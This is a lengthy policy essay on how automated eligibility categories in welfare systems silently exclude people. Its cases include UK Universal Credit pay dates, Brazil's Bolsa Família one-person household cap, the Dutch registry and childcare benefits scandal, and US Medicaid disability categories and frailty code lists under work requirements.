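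In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, the judge Rose (2020) describes Danielle Johnson, who earned £472 a month in a school kitchen and was paid on the last working day of the month. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Whenever a month ended on a weekend, her pay arrived early and fell into the previous period.

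In 2019, for example, 30 November was a Saturday. A worker with Johnson's dates would have received October's pay on Thursday 31 October and November's on Friday 29 November, both in the period from 31 October to 29 November. The next period, from 30 November to 30 December, would have contained no pay because the December payday was the 31st.

The fluctuation did not even out. Working parents like Johnson could earn a fixed amount, the *work allowance*, before the benefit fell. In 2020 it was £292 a month for those who also got help with rent, and each pound above it reduced the benefit by 63 pence. At those rates her normal deduction would be:

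(£472 − £292) × 63% = £113.40 a month, or £226.80 over two months

When both wages fell in one period, it would be:

(£944 − £292) × 63% = £410.76 in the first month and nothing in the second

The difference is £183.96, because the allowance for the month without wages went unused. On the 2019 calendar this would have happened four times, a loss of about £736 over the year. A colleague on the same wage who had claimed on the 10th of a month would have lost nothing.

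Johnson and three other single mothers brought the case in 2018. They also said that because awards swung up and down and arrived in arrears, people ran up overdraft charges and fell behind with the rent. DWP replied that it had to calculate millions of awards automatically each month, which required clear inputs, and that officials could not work out which period each wage belonged to. In January 2019 a lower court held that the regulations already required an adjustment. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in June 2020 but still found against DWP. According to Hall's *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*, it ruled that the department had acted irrationally by not providing another way of calculating these claimants' earnings.

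Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* presents the case as an example of automated processes conflicting with the realities of claimants' lives. The designers had a choice, because the Act under which ministers wrote the regulations allowed them to average earnings over a period. Averaging would have protected Johnson, although it might have misjudged someone with irregular pay.

Under rules that took effect on 16 November 2020, DWP can allocate one of two monthly wages to a different assessment period where this gives a more accurate result (Osborne, *UC and 'double payment' of wages*). When an MP asked about compensation for earlier losses, the minister described only what would happen "in future" (reproduced in Streetguide, *Universal Credit*, 2020). At least one claimant appealed successfully. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the Upper Tribunal judge set aside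 four DWP decisions from 2020 as unlawful and told the department to decide the claimant's entitlement again.

The change applied to monthly wages. An employer who pays every four weeks makes 13 payments a year, so one monthly period in the year normally contains two of them. A claimant paid this way took her case to the Upper Tribunal in *LG v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2021). Unlike Johnson, she never has a month without wages, so she leaves no work allowance unused. Her award still drops sharply once a year, and she has to plan for it.

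### Who counts as a household

A system also has to decide who shares a budget. If a scheme guarantees each family a minimum sum, a couple can gain by registering as two people who live alone. If officials then distrust everyone who registers as living alone, they will wrongly suspect people who really do.

Brazil selects families for Bolsa Família, its main cash benefit for poor families, from a national register of low-income households, the Cadastro Único. After officials noticed a rise in one-person entries, the government blocked payments in April 2023 to 1.2 million people who had registered in the second half of 2022 as living alone (BC Notícias, 2023). They had 60 days to update their details at a municipal office. Officials had some reason for suspicion, since auditors who visited homes in one municipality found signs that some registered "one-person families" did not match the people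 living there. The ministry said it was working gradually so as not to cut off people who were truly alone (A Gazeta do Acre, 2023). An earlier round of checks had already led public defenders to sue, and the court case delayed blocks and cancellations by three months, according to an instruction on gov.br, the government's website.

From September 2023, the government limited one-person families to 16% of the families receiving Bolsa Família in each municipality. According to BC Notícias, officials took the figure from statistics showing that 15.9% of Brazilian homes have one resident. Municipalities at or above the limit could not admit new one-person families, but existing recipients who met the conditions kept their payments.

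The limit excludes people based on how many people living alone are already on the programme, without testing whether an applicant lives alone. If a town has 1,000 families on the programme and 160 of them are people living alone, it has to turn away the next applicant who lives alone, even if she is just as poor. In a town with 150, she would get the money. The 15.9% is also a share of all homes in the country, and the share among poor families in a particular town may be much higher, for example where many older people have outlived their relatives.

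Brasil de Fato (2025) reports that the number of one-person families on Bolsa Família fell from 4.9 million in 2023 to 3.9 million in February 2025, while 6.1 million were on the register. The register also includes people who do not qualify for the programme, so the gap of 2.2 million is not a count of wrongful exclusions. But an interviewee told the outlet that the municipal limit may have shut out some people who met the conditions.

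A law of December 2024 requires officials to interview people who register as living alone, at home, before they can join or stay on the programme, according to the ministry (MDS, 2025). This check is more direct, because an interviewer can see whether there is a second bed or a partner's clothes. But in a town that has reached the 16% limit, a new applicant could pass the interview and still get nothing.

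## Shared status records: the Dutch civil registry and childcare benefits

Dutch officials who decide on benefits take a claimant's address and family details from a registry that another office keeps, and they have to treat those entries as their starting point. Unlike Brazilian interviewers, who can look round a flat and conclude that an entry is wrong, they rarely get to check the entries in person. Because many systems depend on the same set of categories, a person who fits them badly can lose several kinds of help at once.

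### One address for hundreds of decisions

Each Dutch municipality keeps the civil registry for its own residents. The registry covers a person's name, date of birth, sex, address, nationality, partner and children, and it supplies the data for a prefilled child benefit application. Other organisations receive only the fields they have permission to use, but all of them receive the address. The law forbids authorities to ask citizens for information that an office has already registered, according to IISD, a research institute that summarised a case study of the Dutch system.

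Most people gain from this. In *Eindrapport Onderzoek Regeldruk BRP*, Schnetz, Veldwijk and Widlak (2019) measured how much paperwork the registry spares citizens. They found savings of about €36 million a year in ten procedures. Extrapolating to 118 procedures gave more than €250 million, of which they credited roughly half to the registry. That estimate depends on the ten being typical. But they also found that people who were ill, very young or old, born abroad or living abroad often could not use the quick online route, and that any mistake in their data could cause them a great deal of work.

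Arjan Widlak, one of the three researchers, illustrates the problem in *The Digital Cage*, a talk about his book. He describes a model citizen called Esther who travels abroad too often for work and loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her vote.

The process can begin when a public servant doubts that somebody lives at their registered address. Government of the Netherlands' *Address fraud* explains that public servants must report such doubts to the municipality, which can then investigate and visit the home. If municipal staff conclude that Esther has moved away, they end her registration at the address. They make no decision about her parking permit, but other organisations' software receives the new status and applies its own conditions, including that permit holders must be residents. *Deep dive in de digitale kooi* (Widlak, 2018) calls this the snowball effect. Organisations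 that have never dealt with a person attach consequences to a change in her record, and neither she nor the municipality can see how far the consequences extend.

Peeters and Widlak (2018) studied the registry and named this condition in *The digital cage*. The term adapts the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage", an image of a society organised by rules that individuals cannot control. In the digital cage, information architecture and algorithms organise and discipline work that Weber's bureaucracy controlled through rules and procedures. The cage restricts officials as well as citizens. Because data arrive from another office and decisions go out automatically, staff never see the unusual cases that would make them stop and think. In one example, which Nouws and colleagues retell, an office registered a woman's car incorrectly, which left her with large, unjustified tax debts at several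 public organisations. Nobody had told her about the registration, and she could not find out who had made the mistake or who could correct it.

People can also lose out when every entry is accurate. Suppose a homeless man registers at his sister's address so that he can receive post, and her benefit falls because the agency now counts two adults in her household. The municipality needed to know where to reach him and the agency needed to know who shared her costs, but both used the field "address". Widlak calls this the illusion of a shared concept, because a registry that serves many laws cannot define a term to suit each of them. Bits of Freedom's *We are not our data but we are treated as if we are* (2026) makes the same point about income. One organisation counts only a person's salary and another adds benefits and allowances, so a benefit that the first ignores can lead to a wrongful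 refusal by the second.

### Why a correction does not undo the damage

Only the municipality where a person lives can change her entry. If she notices an error while filling in another agency's online form, she has to stop and go to the town hall, or else accept data she knows are wrong. An agency that finds an entry unsuitable can report it, but the municipality judges the report by the law on the registry, not by the agency's benefit law. Widlak compares these reports to a boomerang, because if the municipality leaves the entry unchanged, the agency has to use it again.

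Suppose the municipality does admit its mistake and, in June, restores Esther's registration with effect from March. The registry stores both the date from which the entry is valid and the date on which the municipality recorded it, but Schnetz and colleagues found that many of the systems that receive the data store only one. In such a system, Esther's record shows only that she has an address again in June. The system may restart her payment then, but it cannot recalculate March, April and May, so she has to ask every organisation separately to repair those months. She also cannot prove what went wrong, because she usually cannot trace a decision to the moment when an agency consulted her record.

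Nobody knows how often these silent exclusions happen. Schnetz and colleagues mention "hundreds" of wrong changes a year in a city like Rotterdam, but only as a supposition. They also suspect that data sharing gives many more people a pleasant surprise than an unpleasant one. Widlak proposes that organisations should make automatic decisions only if they can also reverse them automatically, and that corrections should spread as far as the original entries did.

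### The childcare benefits scandal

Marks that one office of the Dutch tax authority put on a person's file also took on a different meaning in another office. Since 2005 the authority's benefits department has paid parents an allowance towards childcare costs, usually in advance, and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros.

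The known number of victims has grown with each count. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on a few hundred families. A later, widely used figure is about 26,000 parents wrongly accused between 2005 and 2019. Some 70,000 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. These counts measure different things because the compensation scheme also covers parents who suffered from the strict rules but were not accused of fraud.

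Four mechanisms turned a paperwork fault, or no fault at all, into a debt that a family could not pay.

A risk model scored applications, and staff checked the ones it flagged. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory, because it could give applicants without Dutch citizenship higher scores than Dutch applicants. Press summaries often mention a related breach instead, the retention of data on dual nationality. Municipalities, the source of this data, stopped recording a Dutch citizen's second nationality in January 2014, but in May 2018 the tax authority still held that information on about 1.4 million people. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

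The tax authority also kept a monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes a feedback loop in how the authority used the list. The models flagged any signal about a listed person and sent it to a caseworker, and until 2019 the authority also trained and tested the models on data from the list. Being on the list therefore led to more checks, which made a finding of fraud more likely, including a wrong one. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

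Other parents came under suspicion as a group. From 2013, special teams investigated childminding agencies and other intermediaries, and the department stopped their customers' benefits. Officials called this the 80/20 approach, after the assumption that about 80% of such a group were cheating and 20% were innocent. The cell was "customer of this agency". As in the worked example of the 200 households, everyone in it received the decision that suited the supposed majority, but nobody had measured the 80%.

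**All or nothing.** The allowance covers part of the childcare bill, and parents pay the rest. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the department set her entitlement for the year to zero. Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000, the allowance covers 90%, or €10,800, and the mother should pay €1,200. She misses one instalment of €200. Under a proportional rule, the allowance would cover 90% of the €11,800 that she and the state actually paid:

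€11,800 × 90% = €10,620, so she repays €180

Under the all-or-nothing rule, she repays €10,800, sixty times as much. The department had the figures to tell her apart from somebody who had invented the childcare, so its categories were detailed enough in this respect and the error was in the rule.

The department could mark a debt as the result of "intent or gross negligence". The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of the first parliamentary inquiry, describes how parents with this label could not get a repayment plan. A family that might have been able to repay €100 a month then faced a demand it could not meet.

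Some people lost their repayment plan because two offices interpreted the same tick box differently. The authority's staff marked cases "1x1" by default when somebody had unknowingly filed a faulty return, to show that the case needed further assessment. Enbergs and colleagues found that caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had received wrong information about the mark and took it to mean proven fraud. Different divisions also entered and changed risk signals in a central database by their own standards, and caseworkers could not tell who had added a signal or acted on it.

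When the government was drafting the law on these allowances in 2004, the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause for unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the department had to process the large number of payments mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt this. Parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it.

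Going to court did little to help parents, because until October 2019 the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach. The 2020 committee concluded that for years these parents had not stood a chance. It also found that ministries had given parliament incomplete information and had compiled court files with their preferred outcome in mind.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Its reply to the inquiry, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), came with a decision to pay victims a flat €30,000. This spares parents from documenting losses that go back ten years or more, although some families lost more than that.

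### Accident or policy

In their later article on the scandal, Peeters and Widlak argue that linked systems can also exclude people, and they dispute a common view in research on administrative burden that burdens are often a deliberate way to discourage people from claiming. When agencies exchange data and analyse them with algorithms, an agency may no longer understand the reasoning behind its own decisions, and then it cannot explain them to the people affected or repair them. The "1x1" box fits this account well. A collector who refused a repayment plan was following a rule about fraudsters and did not know that the person had merely filled in a form wrongly.

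It explains the rest of the affair less well. *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state* (Fenger and Simonse, 2024) traces a growing focus on fraud in Dutch welfare schemes from the 1990s onwards, which culminated in a Fraud Act with heavy penalties for benefit fraud, even where the cause was an administrative error. In 2013 there was public outrage at the news that a gang had briefly registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect allowances, and a ministerial committee on fraud met from that year until 2015. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs warned as early as August 2013 that full repayment was a severe punishment for parents who had not known they were doing anything wrong.

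Van Dam (2020), who chaired the 2020 committee, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and top officials had had several chances since the start of the scheme to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. One was a plan to pay childcare providers directly, which would have spared parents from handling, and later owing, large advances. The government worked on the plan but dropped it.

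How willingly civil servants took part is disputed. An interviewee in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) recalls that administrative bodies resisted the hard political line from the start, even at the highest level, while the public kept demanding zero tolerance. This is one person's account. The committee heard witnesses under oath and could demand documents, but it was asked to look only at ministers and senior officials.

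Probably nobody wanted to ruin innocent families, but the officials who adopted the 80/20 approach knew from its name that every group would include innocent parents, and they went ahead. Nouws and colleagues assume that digital cages do not arise from political or strategic motives, so their study cannot help settle whether such motives played a part here.

### Was the fault in the law or in the software?

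The categories arguably had little to do with the harm, since clerks with card files could have applied the all-or-nothing rule just as harshly. The change in October 2019 is good evidence for this. The Council of State abandoned its earlier reading of the law, and the department no longer had to reclaim a year's allowance over a missing instalment, though neither the registry nor the risk model had to be redesigned. Before then, a test household with one unpaid instalment would not have exposed the fault, because the department and the highest court both regarded an entitlement of zero as correct.

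The 2020 committee's findings support much of the sceptic's case. The committee blamed lawmakers for rules that were "hard as nails" and left no room for individual circumstances. It also blamed the department and the administrative courts, since the law did not compel them to apply the rules so severely. In February 2024 a second, broader parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice") (Tweede Kamer, 2024). Its first conclusion is that much of the misery originated in wrong choices in how laws were designed, introduced, carried out and revised. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), the inquiry also found that the Council of State kept approving the all-or-nothing approach while knowing of its "disastrous consequences", and that a majority of parliament had failed as both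 lawmaker and supervisor.

The law and the software are harder to separate than the objection implies. The cabinet rejected the hardship clause because it wanted a process that could run without exceptions, so the needs of mass processing shaped the statute before any software applied it. The 2020 committee also did not investigate blacklists or risk profiles that included nationality, which were outside its research questions, and for the risk profiles it pointed to the data protection authority's investigation. The committee's emphasis on the law therefore does not show that the software was harmless.

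The data protection authority's finding is the clearest evidence of a fault in the categories, because it concerns who came under scrutiny, not how much a missing instalment cost. The Dutch department used a category it had no right to use when choosing whom to check, then applied a harsh rule to correct amounts. In Robodebt, by contrast, the government calculated the debts themselves from a category too coarse for the law.

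A milder law would have reduced most of the debts to amounts families could pay. But people on the monitoring list would still have faced more checks than their neighbours, and the collectors would still have treated "1x1" as proof of fraud.

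## Programme categories and medical code lists in Medicaid

A mark on a Dutch parent's file could change how officials interpreted the rest of it. In Medicaid, the public health insurance that the US federal government and the states run for people with low incomes or disabilities, labels have this power by design. Roughly 67 million people are on Medicaid, and each qualifies through a category, such as children, pregnant women, disabled adults or disabled adults with jobs. The category determines which income limit applies, which income counts towards it and how much treatment the state pays for.

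The Affordable Care Act of 2010 opened Medicaid to more adults with low incomes through a large category called the expansion group. *Nebraska Medicaid Work Requirements*, a set of slides by Kawamoto and Reigle (2026) for Nebraska's health department, gives the income limit for a single person in this group as about $22,025 a year. Members cannot be pregnant, eligible for Medicaid because of a disability, or on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people. A state therefore has to rule out the other categories before it can correctly place somebody in the expansion group.

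### The order of the tests

Suppose a program checks the categories in order and stops at the first that fits. A disabled woman earns $2,400 a month, and her state has three categories. Disabled workers get full cover if half their earnings are $1,800 or less. Other adults get full cover if their total earnings are $1,800 or less. A limited plan covers only family planning and accepts anyone earning up to $2,600. The woman is entitled to full cover as a disabled worker, because half her earnings is $1,200.

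| Disability in her record | Order of the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Full cover first | Full cover |
| Field empty, so "no" by default | Full cover first | Family planning only |
| Yes | Family planning first | Family planning only |

When the field is empty, the program skips the disabled workers' formula. It counts all $2,400, which is too much for full cover, and moves on to the limited plan. Reordering the tests would not help her, because the state first has to learn that she is disabled. When the program instead tests for the limited plan first, her record is correct and a programmer can fix the problem by moving one test. In both cases she receives an approval letter, and the state counts one more insured person.

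### Michigan's disabled workers

Both faults appear to have occurred in Michigan, according to *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, a July 2026 investigation by KFF Health News, the newsroom of the health policy research organisation KFF. Marie Noon, a former bank manager, has a rare inflammatory arthritis that kept her out of work for eight years. She was working again when she lost her private insurance, and she applied for Medicaid in August 2025. Michigan has a Medicaid category for disabled people with jobs, called Freedom to Work, and the state is supposed to count only half of some disabled people's earnings.

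In September the state refused Noon. The notice gave the wrong income and stated that she was not disabled. When she called, staff did not know about Freedom to Work. She paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines, eight of which she takes every day, and agreed with her doctor to come in less often. The state approved her only in January 2026, after months of appeals.

Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova of Disability Rights Michigan, believes that the state's eligibility system, Bridges, did not identify Noon as disabled, although the state already had that information, and so applied the wrong income formula. Kolosova is inferring this from the outside. Michigan and Deloitte, the consulting firm that operates Bridges, declined to answer detailed questions about the case, and she could not get a meeting with officials to find the cause. Her organisation now hears of two or three such refusals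 a month, but most people who are refused do not call a disability lawyer, so this count does not show how often the fault occurs.

There is stronger evidence that the system checked categories in the wrong order. In September 2024 Malcolm Kletke, a lobbyist for mental health providers, wrote to a senior state official that people who had long had Medicaid because of a disability were "being automatically enrolled in Plan First". Plan First pays for birth control, treatment of sexually transmitted infections and little else, so these people lost the mental health services they relied on. In January 2025 Deloitte's system changed at the state's request, and it now blocks approval of Plan First until it has evaluated every other category.

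A spokesperson for the state said that the change was "not to correct system errors" and that the state "is not aware of any widespread or systemic issues" with disability categories in Bridges. Deloitte said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities". But Kletke had described automatic enrolment, which suggests that the block was more than a precaution against careless caseworkers, and the state denied any problem with Plan First until KFF Health News produced his email. The change would have been unnecessary if Bridges had already tried every other category first. The number of people Bridges misplaced is unknown. Enrolment in the category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over about four years, which the state attributes partly to renewals after the pandemic and to people moving into other categories.

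### Tennessee, Texas and Florida

In Tennessee, a court has examined whether the state checked people's eligibility under every category. TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, launched a new eligibility system in 2019, also built by Deloitte, and members who had lost their cover sued the state in 2020. They claimed that the system did not reliably test for several disability categories, including some that depend on whether a person used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment to disabled and older people with little money (U.S. District Court, 2024). The system cannot tell this from a person's present income and health, so it has to look up a payment that may have ended years ago.

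TennCare (2024) argued in its post-trial brief that it considers all categories and bases of eligibility. Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled against the state in August 2024. According to the Tennessee Justice Center, which helped to bring the case, the members won in whole or in part on whether the state considered every category before it ended somebody's cover. The National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* (2024) quotes Crenshaw's findings that TennCare knew its system ignored, or could not assess, available data it needed. Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court* reports that he also found the agency "sat on its hands for months" before it corrected errors that caused disabled people to lose their cover.

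DiJuana Davis, one of the plaintiffs, lost her cover because the state had put her in the wrong household. KFF Health News' *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems* reports that the data transfer to the new system merged her family's record with another family's. The system then sent her paperwork to an address where she had never lived. She was uninsured for nearly two months, and the hospital cancelled two operations, one of which would have prevented further pregnancies. She became pregnant before she could rebook and developed pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. A TennCare director acknowledged "some design errors" but called the plaintiffs' cases one-time problems that the agency had fixed or was about to fix. Crenshaw's ruling makes the claim of one-time problems hard to accept for the disability categories, though a faulty data transfer may well happen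 only once.

In 2023, Texas enrolled Lilly Livingston, a woman with Down syndrome who was recovering from jaw surgery, in Healthy Texas Women, a limited plan that offers cancer screening and family planning. Her lawyer says she qualified for full Medicaid in several ways. The state has confirmed to KFF Health News that the enrolment was a mistake but denies that her Medicaid lapsed. Her lawyer insists that it did, and that a spokesperson looking briefly at the file three years later would not see what happened. If the state's account comes from its own records, this may have been a silent exclusion.

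Cover under a category can also end too early. A 2021 Florida law entitles women on Medicaid to keep it for 12 months after giving birth. Mandi Rokx had a baby in February 2024, and the state ended her cover on 31 May because, according to its letter, she had not completed her renewal. KFF Health News' *Florida’s Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid* reports on a lawsuit by other mothers. A state employee testified that the agency had learned in April 2023 of a "glitch" that ended cover for new mothers. A Deloitte director testified that a "defect" might have caused losses and that the company had repaired it by April or May 2024. Rokx lost her cover after the reported repair. Florida denied the allegations and said that staff had corrected cases by hand until the repair.

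Nobody outside the agency knows how many mothers Florida wrongly dropped. The plaintiffs cited a state estimate that 19,802 women were removed from pregnancy cover in the first year of reviews after the pandemic, but some of them will have been removed correctly because their 12 months had ended. The estimate also leaves out women, such as Rokx, whose recorded reason for removal was missing paperwork. The Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, reported that about 100,000 eligible people in Texas lost Medicaid because of errors in the eligibility system.

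Deloitte has contracts for eligibility systems in at least 25 states. Its executive Kenneth Smith says the states own the systems and decide their policies. The National Health Law Program, which represented members in Tennessee and Florida, counters that the same errors recur from state to state. A company with half the market would be involved in about half of the failures even if its work were average. KFF Health News investigated only Deloitte's systems, so its reports cannot show whether other suppliers do better. They do show that it can take a lawsuit to find out what order a program follows.

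### A work requirement for one category

From 1 January 2027, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that President Trump signed in 2025, will require adults in the expansion group to work, study or volunteer to keep their insurance. More than 40 states must apply the requirement. Members must do 80 hours of these activities a month, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Disabled people who have Medicaid through a disability category do not have to meet the requirement, but those whom the system has placed in the expansion group by mistake do, unless an exemption applies.

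Members often cannot tell which group they are in. Nebraska Appleseed's *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements*, an advocacy group's page, describes a mother in Lincoln who is legally blind. A state employee told her she would lose Medicaid when her youngest child turned 14, the age at which the exemption for parents ends. She could not check this because her category did not appear on the online portal or on any notice. Before her insurance ran out, she considered having doctors remove the port she needs for daily infusions. Two employees thought she was probably in the expansion group. The third looked it up and found that her record correctly listed her in another category, to which the work rules do not apply.

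### Medical frailty as a list of codes

The law exempts several groups, including parents of children under 14, and people who are "medically frail". It names five kinds of frailty:

- blindness or disability
- a physical, intellectual or developmental disability that limits everyday activities such as washing or dressing
- a substance use disorder
- a "disabling" mental disorder
- a "serious or complex" medical condition

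In June 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, issued a rule that narrows the exemption. According to KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), a person's condition must now belong to one of the five kinds and also significantly impair her ability to work or do the other activities. A "serious or complex" condition must be severe. People who have been in recovery from addiction for five years or more do not count.

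Each state must write a list of diagnosis and other codes that could indicate frailty, and search its own data before asking a member for anything. The data are mostly claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to Medicaid. Every claim carries codes for the patient's diagnosis and treatment, and the state's software looks for codes on the list. If it finds enough evidence, the member is exempt and may never know about the check. If it finds none, the state treats the member as not frail by default, and the member has to come forward.

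Doctors put codes on a claim to get paid for a visit, and the state now uses those codes to judge whether someone can hold a job. As with the Dutch address field, one office collected the data for its own purpose and another uses it to infer something else. Two people with multiple sclerosis may have the same diagnosis code on their claims, even if one keeps a firm's books from home and the other can no longer hold a pen. A list based on diagnosis alone would put them in the same category. If it exempted everyone with the code, it would also exempt the bookkeeper, who would meet the work requirement anyway. Under the June rule, a state can no longer exempt people on a diagnosis alone.

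CMS suggests that states create finer categories by calculating a severity score from claims, or by combining the diagnosis with hospital stays, prescriptions and orders for equipment such as wheelchairs. These measures depend on how much care people use, so they may miss a man who is too depressed to leave the house and gets very little care. CMS does not explain in the rule how states should use the severity of an illness to determine whether someone can work, and KFF expects that many cases will need individual judgement.

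States also have reason to keep their lists short. CMS can audit them, and a state that has exempted people with little or no evidence of impairment risks a financial penalty. An official who is unsure about a code will therefore be tempted to leave it out. People whose codes are left out can still claim the exemption themselves, but they have to know about it and complete the paperwork.

### People without a code

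Some people who are clearly frail have no code for the software to find. New applicants and people who joined recently have no claims, because Medicaid has not yet paid for any of their care. Others have been on Medicaid for years but have not seen a doctor in the past 12 months, and the rule forbids states to consider anything older. CMS's reason is that old information "may not reflect the individual's current condition". That is sensible for a broken hip or a depression that has lifted, but not for a lifelong condition such as an intellectual disability.

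People with functional limitations are especially hard to find. In an earlier brief with the same title, published in May 2026, KFF notes that a diagnosis code for functional limitations exists but that doctors seldom use it, partly because they earn nothing by adding it. Doctors may also use a code that is not on the state's list, or bill after the state has already checked.

The simplest remedy for all these people is to accept what they declare about their own health. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) reports that 29 of 43 states planned to accept self-declarations and only five had ruled them out. The centre argues that the law lets states do this and that a federal demand for further proof would violate the law. The June rule allows self-declaration throughout 2027 where a state has no reliable information. From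 1 January 2028, a state may accept it only once in a person's period of enrolment. Democratic-led states have already sued over the rule.

Several of these provisions can together exclude a person whom no single one would. Suppose a physically healthy man with an intellectual disability joins Medicaid in March 2028. He has no claims, so the state accepts his declaration of frailty. He has no reason to see a doctor that year. States must verify frailty at least every 12 months, even for permanent conditions, so in March 2029 the software searches his claims and finds nothing. The state cannot accept his word a second time, but it can ask for a doctor's statement. He has no doctor who knows him, and one who has just met him may not want to certify that he is unable to work. When New Hampshire tried a similar requirement in 2019, members with health problems struggled to get exemptions because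 doctors often resisted signing such forms.

### Nebraska since May 2026

Nebraska started the work requirement early, applying it to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing members whose renewal fell on or after 31 July. Its expansion group has about 70,000 adults.

Under Nebraska DHHS's *Medically Frail and SUD Treatment Program Exemptions* (2026), the state searches a member's claims for listed codes about 90 days before their cover is due to end. Members with a listed code are exempt automatically. Members without one, and new applicants, have to submit a declaration that describes the condition and names a doctor. They sign it under penalty of perjury, but the state asks for no medical records. According to Nebraska DHHS's *Medicaid Advisory Committee DRAFT Meeting Minutes* (2026), the department told the committee in July that eligibility workers do not decide who is frail and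 that it saw no need for significant changes after the federal rule. This procedure is less strict than what other states will have to do once self-declaration ends, and Nebraska itself plans to move towards automated checks.

The list runs to more than 300 pages and contains thousands of codes for conditions including cancers, HIV, diabetes and heart disease. The state published it a week before the start. Maresh, a critic quoted in Healthcare Dive, said it still lacked codes for some cancers, heart failure and HIV. The list can cover a disease and still omit some of its codes, because one disease may have dozens. A patient is exempt only if the doctor has used a listed code.

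Amy Behnke, who heads Nebraska's association of community health centres, described another gap in an interview for *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* (Grabenstein, 2026). She said the state reads only the primary diagnosis on each claim. If a woman with diabetes sees her doctor about a cough, the primary code is for the cough, so she could see a doctor every month and still have no qualifying code.

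The date of the search matters as well. If cover ends on 31 July, a search of claims 90 days earlier, on 2 May, will miss a cancer diagnosed in June. Eli McCreary of Omaha, then aged 64, learned in June that he had kidney cancer. He also had diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and in March he had left a treatment programme for addiction. NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that his hospital phoned to say he was no longer insured, and that a call centre told him he had not met his work requirement. He cancelled a scan and other tests. The late diagnosis cannot fully explain why he lost cover, because the state's procedure treats addiction as a form of frailty. It is not publicly known which step failed. According to Nebraska Appleseed, McCreary's insurer eventually told him that the problem would resolve itself because he had turned 65.

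By the end of August, Nebraska had refused 557 applications and ended coverage for 533 members because of the work requirement, according to the first results it released in September. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that 92% of the members who lost coverage and 84% of the refused applicants had not provided information the state requested.

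The centre concludes that these people were denied coverage because of red tape, not because they failed to work or to qualify for an exemption. The figures are not enough to support this, because they count procedural denials, and some of the people who sent nothing back may have given up after seeing that they met no condition.

Another 4,434 applicants were not enrolled for "any other reason", a residual category four times the size of the total it accompanies. The state has not explained who is in it. It may be mostly people who earned too much, but it may also include people who gave up partway through the questions about work.

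Nebraska calls its rollout very successful. It reports that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or were exempt and that 93% of existing members kept their cover. The 86% probably leaves out the 4,434 applicants the state turned away for other reasons. If the 557 refusals make up the other 14%, and both figures cover the same months, the state assessed only about 4,000 applicants, which is fewer than 4,434.

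The September data do not include how many people the software cleared without any action on their part. Of the members who kept their cover, 61% were exempt, mainly as parents or as medically frail. A further 2,449 met the requirement, 97% of them by earning $580 a month, which a state can often see in wage records. The centre suspects that the state found many of them through those records but cannot confirm it.

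None of these numbers include people who never applied. Behnke's association usually helps about 15 people a month enrol, but in May it enrolled nobody. She thinks people assumed they no longer qualified or expected the process to be too hard. The association's numbers are small, and one month without enrolments might have other causes.

### The case for checking

Supporters defend the requirement as fair to taxpayers. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called it "common sense" to expect 20 hours a week from able-bodied adults, Good Morning America reports. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, said that millions of able-bodied people on Medicaid sit at home and that stricter rules would repair a "perverted" system. The Congressional Budget Office expects the requirement to save the federal government $326 billion over ten years and around 5 million people to lose coverage.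 One reasonable argument for checking some declarations is that if the state exempts everybody who claims to be ill, only honest people have to meet the requirement. But this argument leaves open how a state should treat people about whom it has no data.

CMS's answer is to check by computer wherever possible. Dan Brillman, who runs the Medicaid centre at CMS, said that a person whose job or exemption shows up in the state's data "should not have to track down paperwork" to prove it. Earlier attempts in Arkansas and New Hampshire support his point. The two states could exempt between half and two thirds of members using their own data. They classed between 72% and 82% of the rest, who had to report, as noncompliant in the first month, according to a report by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, cited by Grabenstein.

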